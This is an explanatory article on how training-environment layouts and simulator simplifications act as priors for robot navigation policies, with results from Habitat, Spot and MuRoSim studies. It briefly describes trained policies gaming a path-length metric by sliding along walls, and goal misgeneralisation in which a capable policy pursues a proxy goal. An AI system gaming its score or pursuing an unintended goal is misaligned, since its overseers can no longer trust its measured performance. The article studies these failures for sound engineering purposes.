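# Structured and random training environments, and policies that overfit to their layouts

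## What it means for a training environment to carry a prior

Engineers often train robots in simulation before using them in real buildings. A simulator is a program that computes what a robot would sense in an imagined place and what would happen if it moved. Designers decide what these places look like, and the places usually follow rules: floors are flat, corridors meet at right angles, beds are in bedrooms, and the goal is always at the far end. A robot can learn faster where such rules hold, because it has less to learn. It can also come to depend on them and then fail in a building where they do not hold. Designers therefore must choose how much regularity to build in, and anyone who evaluates their work needs a way to tell whether the robot depends on it.

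*Beyond Specialization* (Jestel, Bach and colleagues, 2026) describes a system simple enough to serve as an illustration. Its simulator, MuRoSim, is two-dimensional, and the robot is a small rectangle with a laser scanner that measures the distance to its surroundings. The robot is controlled by a policy, a learned rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does. Ten times a second, the policy takes in 1,200 laser distances, the direction and distance of the goal, and the robot's speed, and outputs a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turn.

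The policy is a neural network trained by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. The robot acts, the simulator returns a reward (here positive for progress towards the goal and for reaching it, negative for collisions), and an algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. One training run lasts 100 million steps of a tenth of a second each, or nearly four months of simulated driving, split across 4,096 parallel simulations.

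Each attempt, or episode, takes place in a layout, which is an arrangement of walls, obstacles, objects, start and goal. Papers on games call this a level. A layout generator is a program that produces layouts from fixed rules and random draws, and it can reproduce any layout from a single number, the seed. The rules and draws determine how likely each layout is to appear in training, and these probabilities are the training distribution. Deployment, when the robot is used in the places its makers intended, has its own distribution, which the designer rarely knows. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat the move from simulator to physical robot as one case of mismatch between the two distributions.

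In statistics, a prior is the set of probabilities one assigns before seeing any evidence. A robot's training distribution serves as its prior when the robot enters an unfamiliar building. The distribution is a structured prior if the designer has built regularities into it, such as beds being in bedrooms.

### The average that training maximises

The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. The standard objective, in the form that Kirk and colleagues give it, is the average return over the layouts of the training distribution:

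J(π) = Σ P(θ) · V(π, θ)

Here θ is a layout, P(θ) is its probability in training, and V(π, θ) is the average return that the policy π earns in it. The formula weights each layout by its frequency in training and ignores how often it occurs in deployment. A habit that gains a little in common layouts and loses a lot in rare ones can still raise J. The best policy under this objective therefore exploits whatever is frequent in training, and would score lower if it did not.

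Real training also stops short of the best policy, which leaves more room for failure in rare layouts. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1 and that some kind of layout makes up a share α of training. A policy that fails completely in these layouts but does as well as possible everywhere else has an average return at most α below the optimum. If training only comes within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, it could end with that policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this form for layouts that separate two possible goals, though the arithmetic holds for any rare kind of layout. The theorem shows that such a failure is possible, but how likely it is depends on what the network learns most easily, which the paper does not model.

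### Random layouts are a prior too

A training environment still carries a prior when its designer places things at random. Domain randomisation means training on layouts, appearances or physical settings drawn afresh from a fixed, wide distribution. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, compare it to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the rule that someone with no reason to prefer one possibility should treat them all as equally likely.

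In their example, an agent has to cross a grid in which a program has placed blocks uniformly at random. Such blocks hardly ever line up into a wall. If each square holds a block with probability 1/4, a given row of ten squares is full with probability (1/4)^10, about one in a million. Even if the grid has a few hundred places for such a row, only one layout in a few thousand would contain one. So although the generator can produce any layout, the agent learns next to nothing about walls from training on them.

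"Equally likely" also depends on what the designer counts. Drawing block positions uniformly does not make corridor widths or the number of dead ends uniform, so choosing which quantity to draw uniformly means choosing a prior. Dennis and colleagues accordingly remark that domain randomisation "requires careful parameterization". Even MuRoSim's generator keeps scattered obstacles a minimum distance apart so that the robot can always get round them, and a robot trained there can rely on having a way past every obstacle.

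### A charger and two corridors

For example, a robot stands at a junction between two corridors, each 10 metres long, with a charger at the end of one. The robot cannot see from the junction which corridor has the charger. In training, the charger is on the left 95% of the time.

If the robot searches the left corridor first and the charger is there, it drives 10 metres. Otherwise it drives 10 metres in, 10 back and 10 down the other corridor, for a total of 30. If the charger is on the left with probability p in deployment, a robot that goes left first drives an average of 10p + 30(1 − p) metres, or 10 + 20(1 − p).

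| Search order | p = 0.95 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left first | 11 m | 20 m | 29 m |
| Right first | 29 m | 20 m | 11 m |
| Random order | 20 m | 20 m | 20 m |

Going left first saves 9 metres over a random order when deployment resembles training, and adds 9 metres in a building that is a mirror image of the training layouts. It beats a random order whenever p is above one half, so the prior can help even if p differs from the 95% seen in training.

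However, the objective does not reward hedging between left and right. If the charger is on the left in 51% of training layouts, a policy that goes left first travels 19.8 metres on average, compared with 20 for one that picks a random order, so the best policy always goes left first. A slight bias in the generator leads to the same habit as a strong one, if training runs long enough for the policy to learn it.

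When the charger is always on the left in training, the left corridor is never empty, so the robot is never rewarded for turning back from an empty corridor, and nothing in training teaches it to search on the right. In deployment, a wrong guess may then mean that the robot never finds the charger, where before it meant travelling 20 extra metres. The 5% of exceptions did not change which corridor the robot searched first, but they gave it its only practice at recovering from a wrong guess.

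### What a policy with memory learns

A robot needs memory to recover from a wrong turn. If it came back to the junction with no record of where it had been, it would see the same view as before and turn left again. Jestel and colleagues saw something close to this on a physical robot. With a policy that used only its last three sensor readings, the robot drove into a dead end, came out, and drove into it again. With a policy that had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next, the robot entered that dead end once, looked briefly into another, and then drove to the goal. This result comes from one course in one laboratory, so it is little more than an illustration.

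Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give a general account of what a policy with memory learns. At the start of each training episode the program draws a layout θ from P(θ) and keeps it hidden. The policy has only the history of its own observations and actions. To do well on average it must weigh the layouts that could have produced this history, each by how common it was in training and how well it fits what the robot has seen. That is Bayes' rule:

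P(θ | history) ∝ P(θ) · P(history | θ)

A policy that reaches the best possible training average acts as if it applied the rule, with the training distribution as its prior belief, even though nobody programs the rule in. Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a coin of unknown bias. They trained a small recurrent network to predict tosses in sequences of ten, with a new bias for each sequence. Its internal states came to resemble a running tally of heads and tails, which is what the Bayesian prediction, (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), requires. The added 1 and 2 come from the prior. All biases were equally common in training, so the formula gives one half before the first toss. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) has the same set-up, with gravity or friction as the hidden quantity.

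In Bayesian terms, the charger example shows how a prior can outweigh good evidence. Suppose the robot picks up a signal at the junction that points to the correct corridor four times in five. After training at 95 to 5, the odds on left start at 19 to 1. A reading that points right divides them by four, to 4.75 to 1, and a second independent reading brings them to about 1.2 to 1. The robot should still go left after both, and it takes a third such reading to make right more likely. In a building where the charger is as often on the right as on the left, the robot should go right after the first reading.

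Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four tasks of choosing repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts. They could compute the exact Bayesian optimum for these tasks, and the trained networks behaved almost indistinguishably from it. But the episodes were only 20 steps long, and navigating a building is a far larger problem with no exact optimum available for comparison. Ortega and colleagues themselves call it a very strong assumption that training finds the minimum. For a robot, the Bayesian interpretation is probably best used as a guide to which habits it will tend to develop.

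The comparison with Bayesian updating fails completely where training had no examples. Under Bayes' rule, a prior of zero for the right-hand corridor stays at zero whatever the robot sees. A network may do better or worse than that, because its behaviour in situations absent from training depends on how it happens to generalise, as Ortega and colleagues note.

### Memorised layouts, learned rules and wrong goals

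Researchers say a policy has overfitted when it does well in training and badly elsewhere, but the term covers different faults that a designer should distinguish.

A policy can memorise particular layouts. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect good objects and avoid bad ones in small grid mazes, where the best possible score was 2.1. In the simplest mazes, the best agents trained on ten layouts scored 2.1 on those ten but below zero on new ones. Those trained on 10,000 layouts scored between 1.9 and 2.1 on new ones. Agents could also master up to a thousand mazes in which objects were randomly labelled good or bad, which they must have done by memorising the mazes because there was no rule to learn.

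Testing on fresh layouts from the same generator shows whether a policy has overfit to its training layouts. Kirk and colleagues define the generalisation gap as the average return on the training layouts minus the average return on the test layouts, and the gap is clear for Zhang's agents trained on ten mazes. The same test cannot detect a policy that relies on the generator's rules, because fresh layouts follow those rules too. Jestel and colleagues drew new maps every million steps, or about every 24 seconds of driving per simulation, so their policies had hardly any chance to memorise a map. Yet the policy they trained on scattered obstacles reached the goal on 99.5% of fresh maps from its own generator and on 3.3% of mazes. This is overfitting to the prior, in which a policy relies on a regularity of the training distribution and performs worse where that regularity is absent.

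The robots that hit the maze walls were heading for the right place but had lost competence. A robot that always found its charger on the left in training may instead have learned to go to the end of the left corridor. This is a proxy goal, which earns nearly the same reward as the intended goal in training but differs from it elsewhere. If the charger were on the right, in plain view, such a robot would still drive smoothly to the left and stop in front of a bare wall. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trace the distinction to Christiano, who in 2018 called a loss of competence a benign failure and the capable pursuit of an unintended objective a malign one.

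A success rate, the share of test episodes in which the robot completes its task, does not distinguish between these failures, so someone has to look at where the robot went. The failures also need different remedies. Training with more kinds of wall would help the robot that crashes, but not the robot at the bare wall if every new layout still had its charger on the left.

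## Deciding which simplifications to keep

A simulator simplifies the world before anyone draws a layout. In a typical simulator, the wheels never slip, the robot always receives its exact position, and nobody walks across the corridor. Each of these holds in every training episode, so the policy gets no practice at coping without it, just as the robot whose charger was always on the left got no practice at finding it elsewhere. No designer can remove every simplification, and some do more good than harm. The first step is therefore to list them and decide about each one separately.

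### Four questions for every regularity

The list should contain everything that never varies in training. Most of these things are in the simulator's code and settings: constants such as friction, sensor readings copied from the simulator's record of the robot's position, and rules for what happens in a collision. Events that never occur are harder to find, because no line of code mentions a door that swings open or a person who steps out of a room. Someone who knows the deployment site will probably spot these faster than the programmer.

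For each entry the designer asks:

1. What does it save, in computing time, training steps or engineering work?
2. Does it hold at deployment, and if not always, in what share of episodes?
3. What does it cost when it fails: a detour, a stranded robot, an injury?
4. Can the robot detect that it has failed, and so stop, slow down or switch to another controller?

The questions have to be considered together. A regularity that often fails can stay if failure does little harm and the robot notices it at once. One that fails in a single episode in a thousand may have to be removed if the robot would drive on unaware and fall down a staircase. The table applies the questions to a wheeled robot in an office, and some of the decisions could be different in another building.

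| Simplification | Saves | Holds at deployment? | Cost of failure | Can the robot detect it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat floors | Vertical motion and tilt | Mostly, on one storey | Position error on a ramp, a fall at stairs | Slopes with a tilt sensor, drops only with a sensor that faces down | Keep, and add a drop sensor |
| Static obstacles | Models of how people move | Only in empty buildings | Collision with a person | Yes, from successive scans | Remove where people walk |
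| Exact localisation | A module that estimates position | Hardly ever indoors | Robot stops in the wrong place | Only by checking against its surroundings | Keep in training if a tested estimator replaces it |
| Noiseless motion | Measurements of the real robot | Never exactly | Small if the robot can track its position | Yes, from commanded and actual speed | Keep at first, then add measured noise |
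| Forgiving collisions | Little | No | Robot stuck at a wall | Yes, but the policy has learned no response | Remove |

The experiments below bear mostly on the last three rows. For flat floors and static obstacles the decisions rest on general engineering sense.

### What simplification saves

Current simulators are fast because they run thousands of copies of a scene at once on a graphics processor, or GPU. *SmallSatSim* (2026), a toolkit for robots that float in microgravity, shows how fast this can be with a simple motion model. A single simulation of a free-floating robot ran at 4,500 steps per second. Running 4,096 of them together on one GPU produced 10.9 million steps per second, or more than six days of simulated flight for each second of computing.

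Details slow simulation down, some far more than others. In *IR-SIM* (2026), a lightweight navigation simulator, one robot on one processor core ran at about 10,000 steps per second without a laser scanner and 5,200 with a 64-beam scanner, so the scanner took up roughly half the time. *Network-in-the-Loop at Scale* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with simulated robots that communicate over a 5G network. Training ran at about 1.28 million robot-steps per second (steps summed over all robots) with a simplified network model on the GPU. It would have run at about 15,500 with an established simulator that follows individual data packets. At these rates, a run of 100 million steps takes 78 seconds with the simplified model and about an hour and three quarters with the packet simulator. The slower figure is partly an extrapolation, and the 83-fold difference reflects the much greater detail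 that the packet simulator computes, so it does not compare two programs that do the same job.

Some changes speed up training without simplifying the simulated world. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) explains that older set-ups computed the physics on CPUs and kept copying data to the GPU, where the network was learning. Keeping everything on the GPU cut training on many tasks from days or weeks on thousands of CPU cores to hours on one GPU. *GGraph* (2026) took a similar approach for robots that explore unknown spaces and reached 6,500 steps per second, compared with 244 for the earlier system it replicated. A designer should look for gains like these before giving up any realism, though they may have drawbacks. *GPUSimBench* (2026) found that mainstream GPU simulators trade speed against physical accuracy and against repeatability,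 so repeating the same run can give a different result.

A faster simulator also does not shorten training in proportion. *Isaac Lab* (2025), a GPU simulator for robot learning, measures throughput as the number of steps divided by the sum of simulation time and learning time. If simulation takes 80% of the total, making it ten times as fast makes training 3.6 times as fast, and even an infinitely fast simulator would make training only 5 times as fast. Running more copies of the scene can also hurt training. *GGraph* collected 16,384 steps between network updates, regardless of the number of simulations. Each simulation contributed only eight consecutive steps when there were 2,048 and only four when there were 4,096, and early learning slowed down.

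### A simple motion model that transferred better than detailed physics

*Rethinking Sim2Real* (Truong, Rudolph and colleagues, 2022) reports a case where training in a faster but less realistic simulator did not make robots perform worse when deployed. The study used four-legged robots for point-goal navigation, in which the robot receives the coordinates of a place relative to its starting point, such as 5 metres ahead and 3 to the left, and has to get there without a map of the building. Once a second, the policy took in a depth image and the goal's relative position, and put out a forward speed, a sideways speed and a rate of turn. A separate controller translated these into leg movements.

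The team trained policies in two kinds of simulation. In the detailed kind, the leg controller computed joint torques 240 times a second and a physics engine calculated the forces between feet and floor. The simple kind left the legs out. The program multiplied each speed by the time elapsed and moved the robot directly to the resulting position. If the robot would have overlapped an obstacle there, it stayed where it was.

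On the same hardware, the simple simulation ran 500 million steps in three days and the detailed one ran 50 million in seven, so the simple one ran about 23 times as many steps per day. At one decision per second, those totals equal nearly 16 years of practice and about a year and a half. In a comparison on the A1, a small quadruped, the policy trained in the simple simulation had a success rate 12 percentage points higher, even though the test used detailed physics it had not trained on.

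The researchers then tested the policies on a physical robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot, in a 325-square-metre furnished lobby that had not appeared in training. Each kind of training had produced three policies, and each policy attempted five routes. Policies trained in the simple simulation reached the goal in all 15 attempts. Those trained with detailed physics succeeded in 40% of attempts if they were trained in Habitat and about 67% if they were trained in iGibson. The policies trained with Habitat's detailed physics gave 108 commands per attempt on average, compared with 26 for the simple ones, and came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle 41 times, compared with 3.

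Truong and colleagues give two reasons why policies trained with detailed physics did worse, lack of practice and overfitting to the physics, and their simulated tests support both. Under detailed physics, an A1 policy with simple training in iGibson succeeded in 62.1% of episodes, while one with detailed training there succeeded in 24.2%, even though only the second had trained with such physics. (The test used a more accurate leg controller than training had, so the conditions were not entirely familiar to either policy.) As for overfitting, an A1 policy that succeeded in 49.8% of episodes under Habitat's detailed physics succeeded in 22.3% under iGibson's, although both simulators use the same physics engine. The robot trials cannot separate the effects of the two causes, because the policies that did badly had both less practice and a leg model that did not match Spot's.

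The simple model also spared the team from simulating Spot's leg controller, which nobody outside the manufacturer could have done well because the controller is not public. An outsider would have to guess how it works, and the policy would then learn to compensate for errors in the guess. The team did restore some realism where this was easy. They recorded 6,000 differences between Spot's commanded and actual speeds, and added random errors of the same size in training. Success stayed at 100% and the robot's paths became about 5 percentage points more efficient.

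Fifteen attempts on five routes in one lobby is a small sample, but 15 out of 15 against 6 out of 15 is a large difference. How far the result carries over depends on how work is divided between the policy and the robot's other components. The policy could ignore legs because Spot has a good controller for them. Truong and colleagues say their approach does not suit a policy that has to learn walking itself, or dexterous work with a hand, where contact forces are central to the task. A designer can apply the same test to other details and leave out those that another component of the robot will reliably handle.

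### Policies that slid along walls

The simple simulation handled collisions strictly: a robot that would have hit something did not move. In an earlier version of Habitat, used for the 2019 Habitat Challenge, a point-goal navigation competition, a robot that drove into an obstacle slid along it. Many simulators and game engines do this because it makes steering smoother for a human player.

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, discovered what policies made of it. Researchers in this field usually score a policy by success weighted by path length, or SPL:

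SPL = average over episodes of S · l / max(p, l)

S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, l is the length of the shortest possible path, and p is the length of the path the robot took. Habitat measured p as the straight line between the robot's positions before and after each command. If a robot slid 12 centimetres along one face of a box and 9 along the next, it covered 21 centimetres, but Habitat would have recorded 15, the length of a line through the inside of the box. Sliding let a robot get past an obstacle without steering round it, and measuring p this way made the slide count as a shortcut in the score. Policies learned to press against walls and cut corners. A physical robot's bump sensors stop it on contact, so the same commands leave it stopped at the wall.

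Policies trained with sliding did much worse when it was turned off in simulation. In scans of real buildings, the SPL of a depth-camera policy trained with sliding fell from 0.66 to 0.35. Two other policies trained with sliding, one using colour images and the other using depth estimated from them, lost similar amounts. A depth-camera policy trained without sliding, and with moderate motion noise, fell only from 0.68 to 0.59.

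Kadian and colleagues had set out to answer a broader question, namely whether a policy that beats another in simulation also beats it on a robot. They placed tall cardboard boxes in a laboratory room of 6.5 by 10 metres in three arrangements and made a 3D scan of each. Nine policies then drove the same five routes per arrangement, three times each, both in the scans and on a LoCoBot, a low-cost wheeled robot. The 405 robot runs took 40.5 hours, and the simulated ones less than a minute. From the scores the team computed what they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient, which is the ordinary Pearson correlation:

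SRCC = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (rᵢ − r̄)² )

Here sᵢ is the score of policy i in simulation, rᵢ is its score on the robot, and s̄ and r̄ are the averages over all policies. A value near 1 means that policies with better scores in simulation also tend to score better on the robot, and a value near 0 means that scores in simulation do not predict scores on the robot.

| | Challenge settings | After the fix |
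|---|---|---|
| SRCC for success rate | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC for SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in reversed order (of 36) | 9 | 5 |

With the challenge settings, nearly every policy almost always succeeded in simulation, but success on the robot varied widely, so the simulated success rate was little use for comparing policies. To find better settings, the team tested eleven levels of motion noise with sliding on and with it off. The best combination had no sliding and, to their surprise, no noise. They suspect that the noise model, which came from another group's measurements, did not match their robot. A poor model of an imperfection can evidently be worse than none, which is why measured noise is recommended in the table above.

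The improved figures are probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best of 22 combinations using the same nine policies and the same room on which they report the result. A correlation over nine points is also uncertain. The correlation depends on the quality of the scan as well, and deleting 5% of the surface triangles reduced it by 23%. Even a high correlation measures only relative performance, since a simulator that scored every policy exactly 0.3 too high would have a correlation of 1.

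The result also concerns the simulator used for testing, and the same data show less clearly how sliding during training affects a policy. Among policies that used only colour images, the one trained with sliding did best on the robot, with an SPL of 0.61, against 0.33 and 0.44 for two trained without it. Those two were also trained with motion noise, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sliding. The argument for removing sliding from training is based on the mechanism and on removal having almost no downside.

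The organisers of later Habitat challenges switched sliding off. Other researchers have since applied the correlation measure to robot arms and hands. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared components that turn camera images into inputs for a policy. Across four tasks, the correlation between scores on a standard simulated benchmark and scores on real robots was −0.475, so components that did better in simulation tended to do worse in reality. When the researchers rebuilt the simulation to match the robot tests, the correlation rose to 0.895.

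### Taking away exact localisation

The policies in all these experiments received the robot's position and heading at every step. To supply these in the LoCoBot trials, Kadian and colleagues had to replace the robot's arm with a laser scanner. The scanner's position estimates were off by about 7 centimetres on average, compared with about 40 for the robot's wheel and motion sensors. A run counted as a success only if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of the goal, so without the scanner, the position error alone could have made a run fail even if the policy made no mistakes.

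In *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020) used simulation to measure the effect of removing exact localisation separately from the effect of noisy motion.

| Position information | Motion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Exact | 94.8% |
| Exact | Noisy | 84.2%, or 92.4% after retraining |
| None | Exact | 9.9% |
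| Robot adds up its own commands | Exact | 31.1% |
| Estimated from camera images | Exact | 53.5% |
| Estimated from camera images | Noisy | 6.0% after retraining |

Noise in the motion did little harm as long as the robot had its true position, because it could correct each error at the next step. Without position information, a policy trained and tested under otherwise ideal conditions failed nine times in ten because it could not detect when it had reached the goal. It still got close, ending its episodes 1.6 metres from the goal on average, compared with 0.4 metres for the policy with exact localisation.

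Dead reckoning, which estimates position by adding up movement commands, failed in two episodes out of three because of collisions, even though motion was otherwise exact. When a robot tries to move 25 centimetres but hits a chair leg, it still adds the full 25 to its count and cannot detect the error later.

The better remedy was visual odometry, in which a second network compares two successive camera images and estimates how far the robot moved and turned between them. The robot adds up these estimates and passes the result to the policy in place of the true position. Datta and colleagues emphasised that an engineer can retrain this network for a new floor or a new robot without retraining the policy. In their tests with noisy motion, retraining the network let the robot make more progress towards the goal but raised the success rate only to 5.8%. A conventional system that built a map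 and planned a path on it succeeded 70% of the time under the same noise, by taking long detours.

Better odometry closed most of the gap within two years. Zhao, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Visual Odometry Techniques for Embodied PointGoal Navigation*, started from a kind of policy that succeeded 99.6% of the time under ideal conditions and 0.3% with noisy cameras, noisy motion and no localisation. Their odometry network raised this to 69.8% on the 2020 Habitat Challenge without changing the policy, and to 71.7% after some further training. Part of the improvement came from a geometrical constraint, which penalised the network in training when its estimates for the same two images in opposite orders did not cancel out. Separate networks for moving forward, turning left and turning right helped more. Zhao and colleagues described movement with two coordinates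 and a heading because each episode stays on one storey. This is the flat-floor assumption from the table, and it would introduce an error into every estimate on a ramp, though they say the method extends easily to three dimensions.

Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* that localisation was the bottleneck. With exact positions, their policy succeeded in 99.8% of episodes despite noise in both camera and motion. With a basic odometry network it succeeded in 64%, which they raised to 96%. Giving the network the command that the robot had just executed brought success to 72%. Adding mirror-imaged and time-reversed pairs of images brought it to 77%; architects often build mirror-image versions of the same flat, and flipping the camera image simulates the other version. Tripling the number of image pairs to 1.5 million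 brought success to 85%, a larger network to 88%, and 5 million pairs to 96%. Training the final network took about 5,000 GPU-hours, which gives a rough idea of how much computation the assumption of exact localisation had saved.

But these gains held mainly in buildings from the collection that had supplied the training images. In scans from a different collection, the policy still succeeded in 94.4% of episodes when given exact positions, but in only 79.4% when it used the odometry network. With that network on a physical LoCoBot, it succeeded in one of nine attempts. The robot avoided obstacles well and covered 92% of the distance on average, but it mostly stopped more than 36 centimetres from the goal, which was too far to count as success. The policy no longer relied on the false assumption, but the odometry network depended on how the training buildings looked. Partsey and colleagues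 expect that the network may need retraining for each new robot and perhaps each new kind of building.

These figures date from 2020 to 2022, and the studies differ in details such as the success radius, so they are best read as a sequence of diagnoses. *Unsupervised Visual Odometry and Action Integration for PointGoal Navigation in Indoor Environment* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) later trained the odometry network without true positions, by checking whether its estimate of the movement between two images correctly predicted one image from the other. That would let a robot continue to learn in the building where it works. The division into two parts remains in the MuRoSim policies of 2026, which still take the direction and distance of the goal as an input that something else on the robot has to supply.

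### How much a wrong prior can cost

Experiments like these come after the fact. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on the damage that applies in advance. Their basic setting is much simpler than a building. An agent chooses H times among several options whose average rewards it does not know. A random draw from a distribution P fixes these averages at the start, but the agent believes that they come from a different distribution Q. At each step it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, draws one possible set of averages from them, and takes the option that would be best if that set were the true one. This method is known as Thompson sampling. Compared with an agent that believes P, it loses at most

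2 · H² · TV(P, Q) · B

in total reward. B is the largest possible difference in average reward between two options. TV is the total variation distance, the biggest disagreement between P and Q about the probability of any event. If 2% of deployment buildings have a step in the corridor and no training building does, TV is at least 0.02.

At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with a probability of at most 2 · TV on average, so over H steps the two agents' histories diverge with a probability of at most 2 · H · TV. After they diverge, the agent can lose up to B at every step, or B · H in total. Multiplying this loss by the probability of divergence gives the bound. A tighter proof could not remove the H² in general, because Simchowitz and colleagues construct pairs of priors, with very many options to choose from, for which the loss grows with the square of the number of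 steps.

The formula combines two of the audit's questions, how often a regularity fails (reflected in TV) and how much harm a failure does (B), with the number of decisions over which an early mistake can do harm (H). No agent can lose more than B · H, so the bound is informative only when TV is below 1/(2H). Spot had up to 150 decisions per episode, so training and deployment would have to agree to within a third of a percentage point. For a task with five decisions and a TV of 0.01, the bound is 0.5 · B, or a tenth of the worst possible loss. The bound is uninformative for exact localisation and sliding walls, because they hold in every training episode and in practically no real one, which puts TV close to 1.

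The theorem also assumes an agent whose choices shift gradually as its beliefs shift. The paper extends it to other methods with this property, and to problems where the agent sees only part of its surroundings, as a robot does. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that always picks the most likely option, like the robot that searches the left corridor first, because a tiny change in belief can reverse its choice, and nobody has shown that the theorem covers a trained network.

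A Bayesian agent usually recovers from a wrong prior over a long enough run, provided the prior gave the truth a nonzero probability. Simchowitz and colleagues chose to study short runs because many agents, such as a robot on a single errand, never get a long one.

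## Choosing a layout generator for obstacle avoidance

A training run uses thousands of maps, too many to draw by hand, so a program has to generate the walls and obstacles. The program's rules become part of the training distribution. Jestel and colleagues built four generators into MuRoSim and measured how well a policy trained on maps from one generator performs on maps from the others.

### How the four generators work

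All four generators create a square world with sides of 10 to 20 metres, clear at least five spots that can serve as start or goal, and ensure that the robot can get from any of these spots to any other. Gaps and corridors vary in width between maps. The narrowest are 50 centimetres wide, which leaves the robot 5 centimetres of clearance on each side when it turns in place.

The scattered-obstacle generator is the simplest. It places circles and polygons of random size at random positions, up to a set density, and keeps a minimum distance between them. A robot can nearly always reach its goal on these maps by heading straight for it and steering around obstacles in the way.

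The maze generator starts from a grid of cells with a wall between every two neighbours. It removes walls by a randomised form of Prim's algorithm, which Robert Prim published in 1957 as a way to join points into a network of the smallest total length:

1. Pick one cell as the beginning of the maze and list the walls around it.
2. Draw a wall from the list at random. If the cell behind it is not yet in the maze, remove the wall, add the cell to the maze and put its other walls on the list.
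3. Strike the drawn wall off the list and go back to step 2 until the list is empty.

The algorithm produces a perfect maze, which has exactly one route between any two cells. A grid of 10 by 10 cells has 180 inner walls, and the algorithm removes 99 of them, one for each cell after the first. A robot that takes a wrong turn in a perfect maze has to drive back to where it turned. The Fraunhofer generator therefore also removes a random fraction of the remaining walls, and each removal opens a loop. If that fraction is small, most of the dead ends remain.

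The corridor-graph generator scatters points at random, deletes some, and joins the rest into a network modelled on a Voronoi diagram, which divides a plane into the regions closest to each point. It keeps every link in the network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points, and deletes a random share of the others. It then widens the remaining links into corridors. These meet at many different angles, unlike the corridors of a maze, which meet only at right angles.

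Wave Function Collapse, which Maxim Gumin published in 2016, assembles a map from tiles. The designer supplies the tiles and states which ones can be adjacent; a warehouse rule might allow a shelf beside an aisle or another shelf, but not beside a doorway. At the start, every square of the map could hold any tile. The program picks a square with few possibilities left and chooses one of them at random. It then rules out every tile that no longer fits in the neighbouring squares, which may rule out further tiles in the squares beyond. It repeats these steps until every square has one tile. If a square runs out of possibilities, the program has to backtrack or start again.

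Karth and Smith's *An Intro To WaveFunctionCollapse* describes a hard constraint that every small pattern in the output must occur somewhere in the input. Because the constraint covers only small patterns, it does not determine where an aisle leads or whether the two halves of a map connect. *Constraint-Based Tile Generators* (2021), an article on generating game levels, reports that levels made with the basic method tend to look repetitive and structureless. To avoid disconnected areas, the Fraunhofer generator keeps only the largest connected area of free floor. For variety, it switches between four sets of tiles and rules (obstacle, labyrinth, warehouse and cavern) and scatters random obstacles in zones reserved for them in the tiles. One map can therefore contain an open area, a narrow corridor and a cluttered corner.

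### Specialists on unfamiliar maps

Jestel and colleagues trained four specialist policies, each on maps from only one generator, and a fifth policy on all four generators, with one chosen uniformly at random for each episode. They trained every policy for 100 million steps with each of three random seeds, then tested all the policies on the same 1,000 maps per generator. An attempt failed if the robot hit something or had not reached the goal after 51.2 seconds. The table gives success rates averaged over the three seeds.

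| Trained on | Scattered obstacles | Mazes | Corridor graphs | Tile maps | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 99.5% | 3.3% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 50.7% |
| Mazes | 84.6% | 75.1% | 65.5% | 41.9% | 66.8% |
| Corridor graphs | 93.6% | 50.9% | 96.9% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Tile maps | 98.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% | 93.4% | 86.1% |
| All four | 99.1% | 76.7% | 97.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% |

Training on the hardest maps does not necessarily prepare a policy well for other layouts. Mazes were the hardest maps for all four policies other than the maze specialist. In the first two rows, the maze specialist still reached the goal on 84.6% of maps with scattered obstacles, while the scattered-obstacle specialist reached it in only 3.3% of mazes. But on tile maps, which mix open floor and corridors, the maze specialist did worse than the scattered-obstacle specialist, with 41.9% against 50.5%.

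The tile specialist transferred best, probably because its four sets of rules already produced varied training layouts. It trailed the policy trained on all four generators by 5.4 points on average, and mazes accounted for more than four fifths of that gap. On this evidence, a designer with time to build only one generator should build the tile generator and write several sets of rules for it.

The corridor-graph specialist collided in 29.0% of mazes, which Jestel and colleagues attribute to the tight right-angled passages. Corridor width may also have contributed. Graph corridors were never narrower than 70 centimetres, while maze corridors went down to 50. If the maze generator drew widths evenly from its range, about a quarter of the mazes were narrower than anything this specialist had met in training. The comparison was meant to test the shape of the layouts, but corridor width differed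 too, so anyone who repeats it should give all the generators the same range of widths.

### Collisions, orbits and the effect of mixing

The scattered-obstacle specialist crashed in 96.7% of mazes and never ran out of time. It drove straight at the goal even when a wall was in the way. Training had rewarded it for reducing the straight-line distance to the goal, and no obstacle in its training maps was long enough to make that a bad strategy.

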